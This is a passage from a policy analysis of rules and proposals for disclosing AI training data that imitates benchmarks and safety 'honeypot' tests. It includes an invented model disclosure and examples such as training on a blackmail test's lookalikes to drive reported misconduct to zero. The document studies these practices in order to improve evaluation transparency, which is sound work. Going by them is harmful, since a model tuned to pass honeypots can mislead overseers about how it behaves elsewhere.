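Under the EU's AI Act, every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". These models include the language models behind chatbots, and the rule also applies to models released under open-source licences. Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), post the completed summary on their website by the time the model reaches the EU market, and distribute it with the model.

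The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it covers the data in both examples. For AI-generated data, the developer has to state whether it made the data or had others make it, what form the data takes (such as text or images), and which models generated it. If one of those models is not on the market, the developer also has to give some information about it, which may include a general description of its training data. The developer does not have to disclose what it told the models to write.

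The first developer would tick "yes" and "text" and name its generator. A developer that used the same model to write 30,000 cookery lessons would give the same answers. The honeypot developer's answers would reveal no more. The first developer and the honeypot developer could each mention the resemblance to evaluations in a box for additional comments, but the box is optional.

Lookalike data from other sources belongs in other parts of the form:

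- If an ordinary program fills a template with new names and numbers, as in the problem about Omar's crayons, no AI model has written the data. The developer reports it under "other sources", where it must describe the data in its own words. This question is more open than the one about AI-written data, but "maths problems generated by a program" would probably be enough.
- If the developer buys a ready-made private dataset, it has to name the dataset only if its use is publicly known. Otherwise it gives a general description, such as that the content is machine-generated.
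- If the developer uses a public dataset, it has to name the dataset only if it is "large", which means more than 3% of all the public datasets of that type used in training. For a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text datasets, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. Anthropic's largest set of synthetic honeypots, at 85 million tokens, was about 350 times smaller than that.

The summary would not reliably reveal copied test items either. Developers have to list the websites they scraped the most content from, but an entry for GitHub does not show whether the scraped code included MBPP.

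The summary has these limits because its main purpose is to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright. The European Commission requires finer detail only where people need it for that purpose, and it chose to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". To add a question about lookalike data, the Commission would probably have to explain how a misleading score affects someone's rights. It could start from its own notice, where it mentions consumer rights and says that researchers should be able to "critically evaluate the implications and limitations" of a model. The Commission intends to review the template where necessary as technology changes.

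The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office would have little basis for fining a developer for leaving out something the template does not request.

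### The EU code of practice

The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to help them comply with other parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for documenting a model. In the copy published by the compliance-software company Dastra, signatories describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data where applicable".

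This wording comes closer to covering lookalike data than the public summary does. Showing a generator GSM8K problems is part of the method, so a full answer from the first developer would mention it. The form also has an item on how and why the developer made key design choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. The honeypot developer might explain there that an earlier version of its model had failed the test.

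A vaguer answer might also be acceptable. The form's sample answer about the training process describes one stage as ten passes through data on people's preferences, intended to make the model more useful and align it with human values. At that level of detail, the second developer could write that it trained on synthetic examples of good behaviour, without mentioning that they resembled the test.

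According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, each item in the form is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build the model into their own products, so the public may never see the answers. A regulator could therefore learn about lookalike data that ordinary readers of the model's scores don't know about. This resembles the confidential disclosure that some evaluators favour, except that the recipient is a public authority.

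The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, welcomed the addition of synthetic data to the final code. Its *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* also recommends machine-readable documentation for datasets, so that people can search and compare it. If lookalike data were documented this way, someone could look up every model whose developer reported imitating a given benchmark.

#### Evidence that results hold outside the test

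The code has a separate chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. According to a footnote in *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to this chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. A result has external validity if it also holds in real-world conditions.

Honeypot training bears directly on that requirement because it makes passing an evaluation weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. But the developer could supply other evidence by testing the model in unfamiliar situations, without mentioning the honeypot training. Because the requirement concerns the quality of the evidence, it might lead a regulator to ask about training data, but it does not clearly oblige the developer to volunteer the information.

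### NIST's draft documentation templates

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft templates for describing datasets and models to the public. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) stress in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that the templates are voluntary. Four of the fields could reveal synthetic training data made to resemble evaluations.

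| Field | What the developer describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic generation of data | The software used, how the data entered the dataset and what share of the dataset is synthetic | Recommended if the dataset contains synthetic data |
| Point of use in training | The stage of training that used the dataset | Recommended if training had several stages |
| Training data role | The purpose of the dataset, relative to the model's intended use | Optional |
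| Training data limitations | Any quality issues that affect how well the model generalises | Optional |

The last two fields are the most promising. If the first developer found that its 30,000 problems raised the GSM8K score but not the scores on other maths tests, it could report this as a limitation of the data. It could more easily give an uninformative answer in the purpose field, because "to improve mathematical reasoning" would be true whether or not the problems imitated GSM8K.

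Even the recommended fields are optional, so a developer can leave all four fields blank and still claim to follow the templates. A developer that can't reveal a dataset should still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, but only as far as this suits its own objectives.

The templates also have fields for evaluation datasets, but none for the overlap between training and evaluation data. A developer could describe both honestly without disclosing that the training data imitates the evaluation data.

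NIST's draft lets any interested group write a "profile", which adapts the templates to a particular use by adding fields or making optional ones compulsory. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of a profile for medical datasets that requires a privacy policy. A profile for language models could similarly require developers to list the evaluations that their synthetic data was made to resemble. Following the profile would still be voluntary, but a developer that left out the list could not claim to conform to the profile.

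NIST took comments on the draft until September 2026 and plans to submit a final version to the ISO standards process. It expects to be one of many contributors there, so the fields may change.

### Guidance for evaluators

The clearest official wording on training data that imitates evaluations appears in guidance for the people who test models. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warned evaluators that models trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may score higher than they would on unseen data. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

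The word "formats" extends the warning beyond copied items. It would cover the 30,000 maths problems, and even training tasks that share only Terminal-Bench's file structure. The guidance tells evaluators to consider this risk but doesn't ask developers for the information needed to assess it. Its one suggestion for reducing the risk is to keep a benchmark's questions or answers private.

The same document has much stricter advice about what evaluators do themselves. An evaluator that adjusts its prompts to improve a model's performance should divide the benchmark into three separate sets: a handful of items for exploring, typically 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance therefore asks for more documentation from an evaluator that rewrites one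 prompt after seeing the test items than from a developer that writes 30,000 training problems at that stage.

The guidance does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, so it leaves out honeypots. But it advises evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested and to discuss how this might affect the results. Readers of such a report would learn of a possible effect of honeypot training, but not that the training had taken place.

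NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also proposes voluntary practices for running benchmarks, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Its intended users include developers, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

#### Hidden tests

An organisation that runs a benchmark can also set conditions for entry. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation programme called AITE, in which developers never get access to the test data. NIST presents this as a way to reduce contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video-based public safety.

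Hidden test data would not stop a developer from generating thousands of tasks in the same format. An operator could partly address this by asking each entrant whether it had trained on public or synthetic tasks in that format, and could insist on an answer by refusing to list the scores of those who did not give one.

### Reporting overlap

Zhang and colleagues would accept either open training data or published figures for the overlap between training and test data. Developers who published figures had to give one for each test and clearly describe how they calculated it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell short because Google gave too little detail about its method. Apple qualified by describing how it had filtered test items out of its training data, which Zhang and colleagues accept as "an implicit 0".

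An overlap figure of zero could mislead readers about lookalike data. The first developer could filter out a few copied GSM8K problems and report no overlap while keeping all 30,000 imitations in the training set. If it published the training data instead, anyone could find the imitations.

A single overlap figure can also combine different kinds of matches. Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, for runs of words that also appear in well-known tests. Some matches were leaked questions, but others were news quotations, song lyrics or product names. One match, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list", was the opening of a question from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They take this match as a sign that the data contains LSAT questions or similar ones. Even a word search can therefore find evidence of imitation,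 but readers will see it only if the developer reports what kinds of text matched.

Proponents of a shared protocol tried to get every developer to use the same benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere were among the few that showed interest.

#### Counting semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend going beyond word matching by using a small, openly released model that detects semantic duplicates. They also want people who use such filters to report how many duplicates they find. The first developer would then have to count its closest imitations of GSM8K problems, even if they shared no wording with the originals.

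A useful report would need to give at least the share of test items with a duplicate in the training data and the frequency of those duplicates. For MBPP and Olmo 3, 100% of test items had at least one duplicate, and duplicates of each item made up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. Reported alone, the 100% figure would make the contamination sound overwhelming, while the frequency would make it sound trivial.

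The developer should also say whether it removed the duplicates its filter found. If it did, the count covers only text that never reached the model and omits the missed duplicates that did. The count would also leave out data that resembles a test without duplicating any of its items.

### A control benchmark beside each score

The other main recommendation from Spiesberger and colleagues is to report a control benchmark beside each target benchmark. This is much more practical than the other proposals because nobody has to decide what counts as lookalike data, and the developer doesn't have to search its training set or reveal anything about it. The rule would also catch accidental resemblance, since it measures the effect of the data, whatever the developer intended.

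The two scores have to come with a baseline, however. Before Olmo trained on one kind of MuSR duplicate, it scored 66% on unseen MuSR items and 28% on the TrueDetective control, a gap of 38 points. Afterward it scored about 86% and 29%, a gap of 57 points. Without the earlier scores, a reader might attribute the whole 57-point gap to the training. Only the 19-point increase is a sign of shallow generalization, and a weak one, since TrueDetective was a poor control. A developer could provide a baseline by reporting both scores for its previous model, or for the same model before the relevant stage of training.

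A developer that chooses its own control could pick one it had also imitated. An outside evaluator could choose the control instead, or the benchmark's operator could name one in advance, although developers might then imitate that one too.

### Reporting safety evaluations

Dangerous-capability tests already have a detailed reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for what system cards report about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies helped draw it up. Developers can use it to write their reports, and outsiders can use it to grade them.

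The checklist calls for, among other things, an example test item, the exact model version, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the results that would disprove the developer's conclusions. It has no item on whether the model trained on material similar to the test.

The omission is less serious for this kind of test than for honeypots. Training a model on questions that resemble a biology test will probably raise its score and make it look more dangerous, so the error is on the side of caution. It is more worrying if a developer trains its model to refuse questions like those in the test. The score could then fall even though the model still has the knowledge and would reveal it if someone phrased the question differently. The checklist partly covers this case, because the developer has to report which safety measures were active during testing.

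Training a model on data that imitates a honeypot test makes the model look safer, but STREAM does not cover honeypots. McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple, and they expect to revise it over time. An extension to honeypots would need a question about training data that resembles the tests.

STREAM also has a procedure for sensitive information that would suit honeypots well. If publishing a detail could help someone misuse a model, the developer leaves it out of the public report and gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The report then includes a statement from that body. A developer could likewise disclose publicly that it had trained on honeypots similar to the test, and let an assessor compare the scenarios and state how close they were.

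*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards published before the STREAM standard existed with that standard. It looks for changes that would noticeably help readers and for recommendations that developers may find hard to follow. If STREAM's checklist had an item on training data that resembles evaluations, a comparison like this would show which developers had not addressed it.

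### Where the gap lies

| Rule or proposal | Who discloses | To whom | What they disclose | Does it reach lookalike data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary (mandatory) | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The public | Whether they used AI-written data, its form and the models that wrote it | Shows that synthetic data exists, but not what it resembles |
| EU code, documentation form (voluntary) | Companies that sign the code | Regulators and companies that build on the model | "Models and methods used to generate synthetic data" | Probably, if the answer is detailed |
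| NIST templates (voluntary draft) | Any developer that adopts them | The public | How synthetic data was made, and optionally its purpose and limitations | Possibly, in optional fields |
| Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (voluntary) | Outside evaluators | Readers of their results | Remarks by the model about being tested | Warns about training on "formats", but developers disclose nothing |
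| Overlap reports, Zhang and colleagues (proposal) | Developers that publish scores on public tests | The public | Training data or overlap figures | Yes with open data, but rarely with word-matching figures |
| Duplicate counts, Spiesberger and colleagues (proposal) | Anyone who filters training data for duplicates | The public | The number of semantic duplicates found | Only the closest imitations |
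| Control benchmarks, Spiesberger and colleagues (proposal) | Anyone who reports a benchmark score | The public | A second score from the same field | Can show its effect, but not the data |
| STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues (voluntary) | Developers that test for chemical and biological risks | The public, or an independent body for sensitive details | How they ran and interpreted the tests | No item on similar training data |

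The official rules mostly treat training data and test results separately. A developer describes its synthetic data in one place and its scores in another, and does not have to say that it made the data with a particular test in mind. Researchers' proposals connect the two but are not binding, and the figures they request can miss data that imitates a test without duplicating it.

The gap is wider for safety results. The proposal for overlap reports applies to public tests, while developers often keep their honeypots private. The international guidance excludes tests of a model's behaviour, and STREAM covers chemical and biological risks. The EU summary does apply to a developer that trains on honeypots, but the developer could complete it by reporting that it used synthetic text and naming the model that wrote it.

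## Where a disclosure duty could draw the line

A disclosure duty needs a trigger, a fact about the data or the score that obliges the developer to disclose. A duty triggered by any resemblance to a test would cover most training data, because ordinary programming posts already duplicate every item in MBPP. Limiting the duty to copied test items would miss nearly all lookalike data. A rule between these two could depend on the developer's intent, a measured likeness to the test, or the effect on scores. Intent is the most workable trigger, provided the rule is based on what went into the data and not on the developer's motives. Likeness and effect are more useful as checks.

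### Intent

A disclosure duty triggered by intent would require a developer to disclose data it made with a particular test in mind. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines benchmaxxing in roughly this way, and includes writing examples similar to a benchmark's, tuning a model to the benchmark's answer format, and guessing what its grader rewards.

Only someone with access to the developer's records can check intent. The instructions staff gave the generator, or the order they sent to a supplier, would usually be enough to establish it. An outside assessor, or a regulator with the power to demand documents, could read these records.

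A developer could evade the duty by keeping the benchmark's name out of its records. Asking for "command-line tasks with a container and test scripts" produces much the same data as asking for tasks like Terminal-Bench's. A rule based on inputs would be harder to evade this way. It could apply whenever the data was made using the test's items, description, file or answer format, or scoring rule, or the particular cases that a model had failed.

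That list deliberately omits benchmark scores. Nearly every developer checks them while choosing data, so if the list included them, developers could all comply with the same uninformative sentence. But without them, a rule about inputs would not cover the narrow repairs that AI agents made for Chen and colleagues by working towards a single benchmark score.

A disclosure duty triggered by the developer's intent would also cover data that taught a model the general skill being evaluated. For example, some of the prompts that the Tulu 3 team wrote from IFEval's constraints presumably made the model better at following instructions in general. But disclosing such data is not an admission of wrongdoing, so an unnecessary disclosure would only add a few sentences to a system card.

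### Likeness

A rule could instead require developers to compare their training items with the tests they report and disclose every item whose similarity to a test item exceeds a set threshold. The main advantage is that anyone with both datasets can repeat the measurement. The rule would have to name the model used to turn texts into vectors, because different models can score the same pair differently. For private honeypots, only the developer and the assessors it invites could run this check.

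A developer could easily evade the limit by generating 50,000 tasks, running the official check on them and keeping those that score just under it. The developer would then comply in full, even though its training set still had the test's format and topics.

The trigger also catches innocent text, because many of even the most similar pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues checked were not duplicates.

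Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, decline to set a universal threshold. They call contamination "distributional" when the test items are new but the model knows their pattern well enough to skip the intended reasoning. Whether that has happened depends on what the test is meant to measure. Training on ten thousand long-division problems doesn't undermine a test of long division, but it would undermine the same test if someone presented it as a measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

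### Effect

Instead of a threshold, Angulo and colleagues propose a procedure that outsiders can follow without the training data. Before scoring, the evaluator settles on a set of changes that don't affect the skill being tested, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. The evaluator then reports scores on the original and altered items, with margins of error. If the gap between them is larger than chance would explain, it counts as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

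Comparing a model's scores on original and altered test items can miss training on lookalike data, because a model that has learned the template should do equally well on both. To detect such training, an evaluator also needs a control benchmark in another format and a baseline.

An effect trigger can also apply when something other than training data caused the gap in scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the MaxxBench comparison and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on 89 familiar coding tasks and 62.5% on MaxxBench's altered versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. A rule with a ten-point limit would have required both developers to explain the drops. But the two drops are similar in size, which we would also expect if the altered tasks were simply harder. Dekoninck and colleagues show that correcting for difficulty is not trivial, because the relationship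 between scores on two tests need not be linear.

A developer could avoid a duty triggered by the control result by training for the control as well. The effect is also unknown until training is over, so a developer would learn too late which records it had to keep. It makes more sense to require the control result as part of the disclosure than to make the disclosure depend on it.

### Hard cases

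The last column of the table gives the most reasonable answer under a rule about inputs.

| Case | Made with the test in view? | Similar to the test items? | Gain confined to the test? | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises on a tested subject | Not normally | A few, by chance | Not normally | No |
| The benchmark's public training split | Yes | Often | Varies | Yes, in one sentence |
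| Environments from a vendor that copied the format | By the vendor | In format | Varies | Yes, and the buyer should ask |
| Output of a teacher model that had memorised the test | No | Perhaps not at all | Unclear | Name the teacher |
| Honeypots written to cure a fault that a test revealed | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, beside the result |
| Data made before the test existed | No | In format, if the test follows an older one | Less likely | Only if it imitated the older test |

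Textbook exercises become a harder case when a developer uses the test to choose the subject. Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *From Amateur to Master*. They identified the five MMLU subjects, including econometrics and microeconomics, in which a small Llama model trailed a larger one by the most. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote textbooks and exam-style questions on those subjects from prompts that gave the topic and audience but no test items. A tutor would do much the same for a pupil who had failed econometrics, and the practice seems too ordinary to need disclosure.

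These results show how an effect trigger could misfire. Accuracy in the five subjects rose from 41.1% to 44.1%, while the average for the other 51 MMLU subjects rose by only 0.7 points. A model that has read econometrics textbooks ought to improve more at econometrics than at law, so a narrow gain like this could come from learning the subject. The right control would be another econometrics exam.

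A developer that trains on a benchmark's public training split has done nothing irregular, and disclosing this is partly for its own protection. Zarzecki and colleagues found that no method they tested could reliably identify which split of a benchmark a model had trained on. An outsider who detects a model's familiarity with GSM8K therefore can't tell whether the developer used the training split, which is permitted, or cheated by using the test split. A sentence in the system card would explain the familiarity.

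#### The vendor's format

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) work for Surge AI, which sells training data. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, they describe training the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 of the company's tasks. They acknowledge that the tasks mirror the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but write that nobody selected them to improve a benchmark score and that none overlaps with or derives from an item in the six benchmarks used for testing.

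All six scores rose. They rose by 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two tests closest to the training tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent builds a complete system over several hours, the model went from solving 1 task in 20 to 5 in 20. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the agent program, since four of the six tests used the same kind as the training. But scores also rose by more than 14 points on the other two tests, which used unfamiliar agent programs, so the training probably taught general working habits as well as a format.

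A rule about inputs would still cover these tasks because their format came from the benchmarks, which seems right. A developer that bought them could repeat the seller's statement in two sentences, and readers would know to look at SWE-Marathon before Terminal-Bench. A developer that never asked its supplier should have to say so, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be not to ask.

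#### The teacher that knew the test

Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", which may have been trained on the test. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) simulated this for models that rank search results. The students improved significantly even when leaked test data made up less than 0.1% of the teacher's training examples. The paper also notes that it is hard to find out what a closed teacher was trained on.

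In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model on the questions in GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, and had it generate either lists of numbers or answers to unrelated everyday prompts. They then trained a small student model on that output alone and compared it with a student whose teacher had not trained on the benchmark. In a parallel experiment with ARC-Challenge, they trained the teacher only on the benchmark's public training portion.

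| Test and training material | Student before | Student of ordinary teacher | Student of benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, lists of numbers | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, everyday answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, lists of numbers | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, everyday answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

The number-list result on GPQA is weak evidence, since the two students differ by only three questions out of 198, but the ARC-Challenge gaps are much larger. If the effect is real, a student can benefit from a test without training on anything that resembles it. A similarity search would then find nothing, and the student's developer would not have intended the gain. The developer can at most name the teacher, which EU law already requires for models that write synthetic data, and state whether it knows what the teacher trained on.

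#### Repairs and older data

If the duty depends on whether a developer meant to imitate an evaluation, it covers honeypots written to fix a fault, however good the reason for writing them. The duty should apply to published results, and developers should stay free to train on such data. A developer that trains on imitations of its blackmail test and then stops citing that test as evidence has misled nobody. If it keeps reporting a blackmail rate near zero on that test, it should disclose the training in the same paragraph.

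Data created before a test can't have been modeled on it, but many new tests are revisions of old ones. Surge AI collected its tasks before four of the six benchmarks were released. One of the four, Terminal-Bench 4, is Terminal-Bench 3 with 8 tasks removed and 19 fixed, and both continue a series whose format the company had followed. Mehta and colleagues sensibly count those two as one test in their statistics. A disclosure rule should also treat successive versions of a benchmark as one family. Otherwise, data made to resemble one version would not count as resembling the next.

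### What disclosure would cost

#### Trade secrets

Developers have a fair claim to keep their methods private, but a disclosure can identify the test and the kind of data without revealing how the data was made. The reporting form proposed by Angulo and colleagues also lets the reporter enter "unknown" for any kind of contamination and give a reason: nobody could know, nobody checked, or the developer is keeping the answer confidential.

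If every developer withheld its answer, the form would achieve little. A leaderboard could discourage this by counting "withheld" as a yes. False answers are a harder problem, and Angulo and colleagues concede that outsiders can't verify the entries.

Disclosure also takes up space. In a study by Angulo and colleagues, two coders checked what 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations disclosed about the scores they featured. Only about three documents fully reported a check for distributional contamination. System cards disclosed the least overall, which the researchers attribute to having to cover dozens of evaluations in limited space. A duty that applies only to tests the training data imitates would at least keep the list of required disclosures short.

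#### Hints for gaming the test

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, warns that publishing a safety test's exact prompts, reusable templates or steps for disguising a request can help people misuse models. Publication also makes it harder to confirm that later models did not train on the material. The paper proposes publishing aggregate results and letting affected organisations and authorised reviewers see the details.

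The same split would work for lookalike data. A developer could disclose that it trained on 6,000 scenarios similar to a test, which would give almost no help to anyone trying to cheat on it.

#### The penalty on open developers

The third drawback is the most serious because it affects the developers who deserve it least. Developers that publish their training data, as Olmo 3's makers do, expose themselves to scrutiny, and publishing a model has a similar effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models and marked as wrong every test item that a model had recited. The average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four to last. Baidu may well deserve that result, but a company that keeps its base model private avoids this test.

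A universal duty to disclose would reduce the advantage of staying silent, and so would a norm that penalized silence. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. If leaderboards enforced this, a developer that disclosed nothing would lose its place, whereas today its scores look uncontaminated. Readers would also have to learn to judge developers by how thoroughly they searched for overlap with the test, because a developer that reports 25 near-duplicates has told them more than one that reports none and doesn't explain how it looked.

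### A model disclosure

The following statement, for an invented model, takes about 150 words.

> We made training data to resemble two evaluations in this card, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the workplace honeypots. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a language model wrote 24,000 command-line tasks in the benchmark's file format. Its instructions included the benchmark's public description but none of its tasks, though we do not know whether the model had trained on Terminal-Bench. We bought 3,000 more tasks in the same format from a supplier, and together the two sets made up 18% of our reinforcement learning tasks. After an earlier version failed the honeypot test, we wrote 6,000 similar scenarios for fine-tuning, which made up 2% of the examples at that stage. We also trained a second version without any of this data. Adding the data raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 58% to 71%, and on our server-repair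 test, which we did not imitate, from 41% to 46%. Misconduct fell from 12% to 0% on the honeypots and from 3% to 2% in simulated office work, which we also did not imitate.

A firm choosing a coding agent can see that the Terminal-Bench score rose by 13 points and the control score by 5. The Inflation Score of Thankaraj and colleagues is (71 − 46) − (58 − 41) = 8, so much of the gain looks specific to the benchmark. A regulator can see that the perfect honeypot score came from a test that closely resembled the training data, and that misconduct elsewhere fell by only a third.

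The statement omits the prompts, the supplier's name and the method for filtering out bad tasks, which are the parts a rival would want. The second training run is the main expense. A developer that can't afford one could give figures for a smaller model and state that they come from it.

#### A real likeness report

The appendix to *From Amateur to Master* contains the other kind of report, based on similarity. Neema and colleagues turned their generated samples and the MMLU questions into vectors, found the closest question to each sample, and counted the samples with a similarity of at least 0.8. The share ranged from 0.02% in mathematics to 0.28% in psychology, which works out to 25 of 20,685 samples overall. Before training, the team removed any text with a similarity above 0.9.

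The appendix also gives examples, which are more informative than the percentages.

| Subject | Generated question | Closest MMLU question | Similarity | Above the 0.9 cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | The primary difference between classical and operant conditioning | The major difference between them | 0.987 | Yes |
| Statistics | What a sampling distribution is, and how to construct one | What a sampling distribution is | 0.929 | Yes |
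| Mathematics | How many committees of 5 a club of 15 can form, then a harder question about officers | How many committees of 5 a group of 15 can form | 0.834 | No |
| Microeconomics | The fundamental problem that the subject addresses | The subject's primary focus | 0.831 | No |

The filter fails most clearly on the committee question. Its first part is the test question, with the same numbers and the same answer, 3,003. The committee question still passes because the added part about officers makes the whole text less similar. The microeconomics question scores almost the same, but it is the sort of question any introductory book would ask. A cut-off low enough to remove the committee question comes within 0.003 of removing the microeconomics question too.

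Only one mathematics sample reached 0.8, so it must be the committee question. The report does not give the number of samples below 0.8 that also contain a test question. Neema and colleagues conclude that there is little or no contamination, and that the closest samples cover topics any student of the subject would meet. The second conclusion is fair for the conditioning question, but not for a problem with the same numbers as the test question.

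Even a perfect count of duplicates would leave out most of what the invented disclosure contains. It wouldn't show that MMLU results determined the choice of subjects, that the questions were in exam style, whether Gemini had itself trained on MMLU, or how the training affected other scores. The paper does report much of this elsewhere. The team mixed the 32 million tokens of synthetic text half and half with general text for continued pretraining. On tests outside MMLU, the larger model rose from 26.6% to 28.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and stayed at 28% on GSM8K.

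A reader who found all those passages would know about as much as a reader of the 150-word statement. A sentence on the likeness count would still be worth adding to the statement. It would give the number of near-copies a search found, the cut-off for likeness, and what the developer did with the near-copies.
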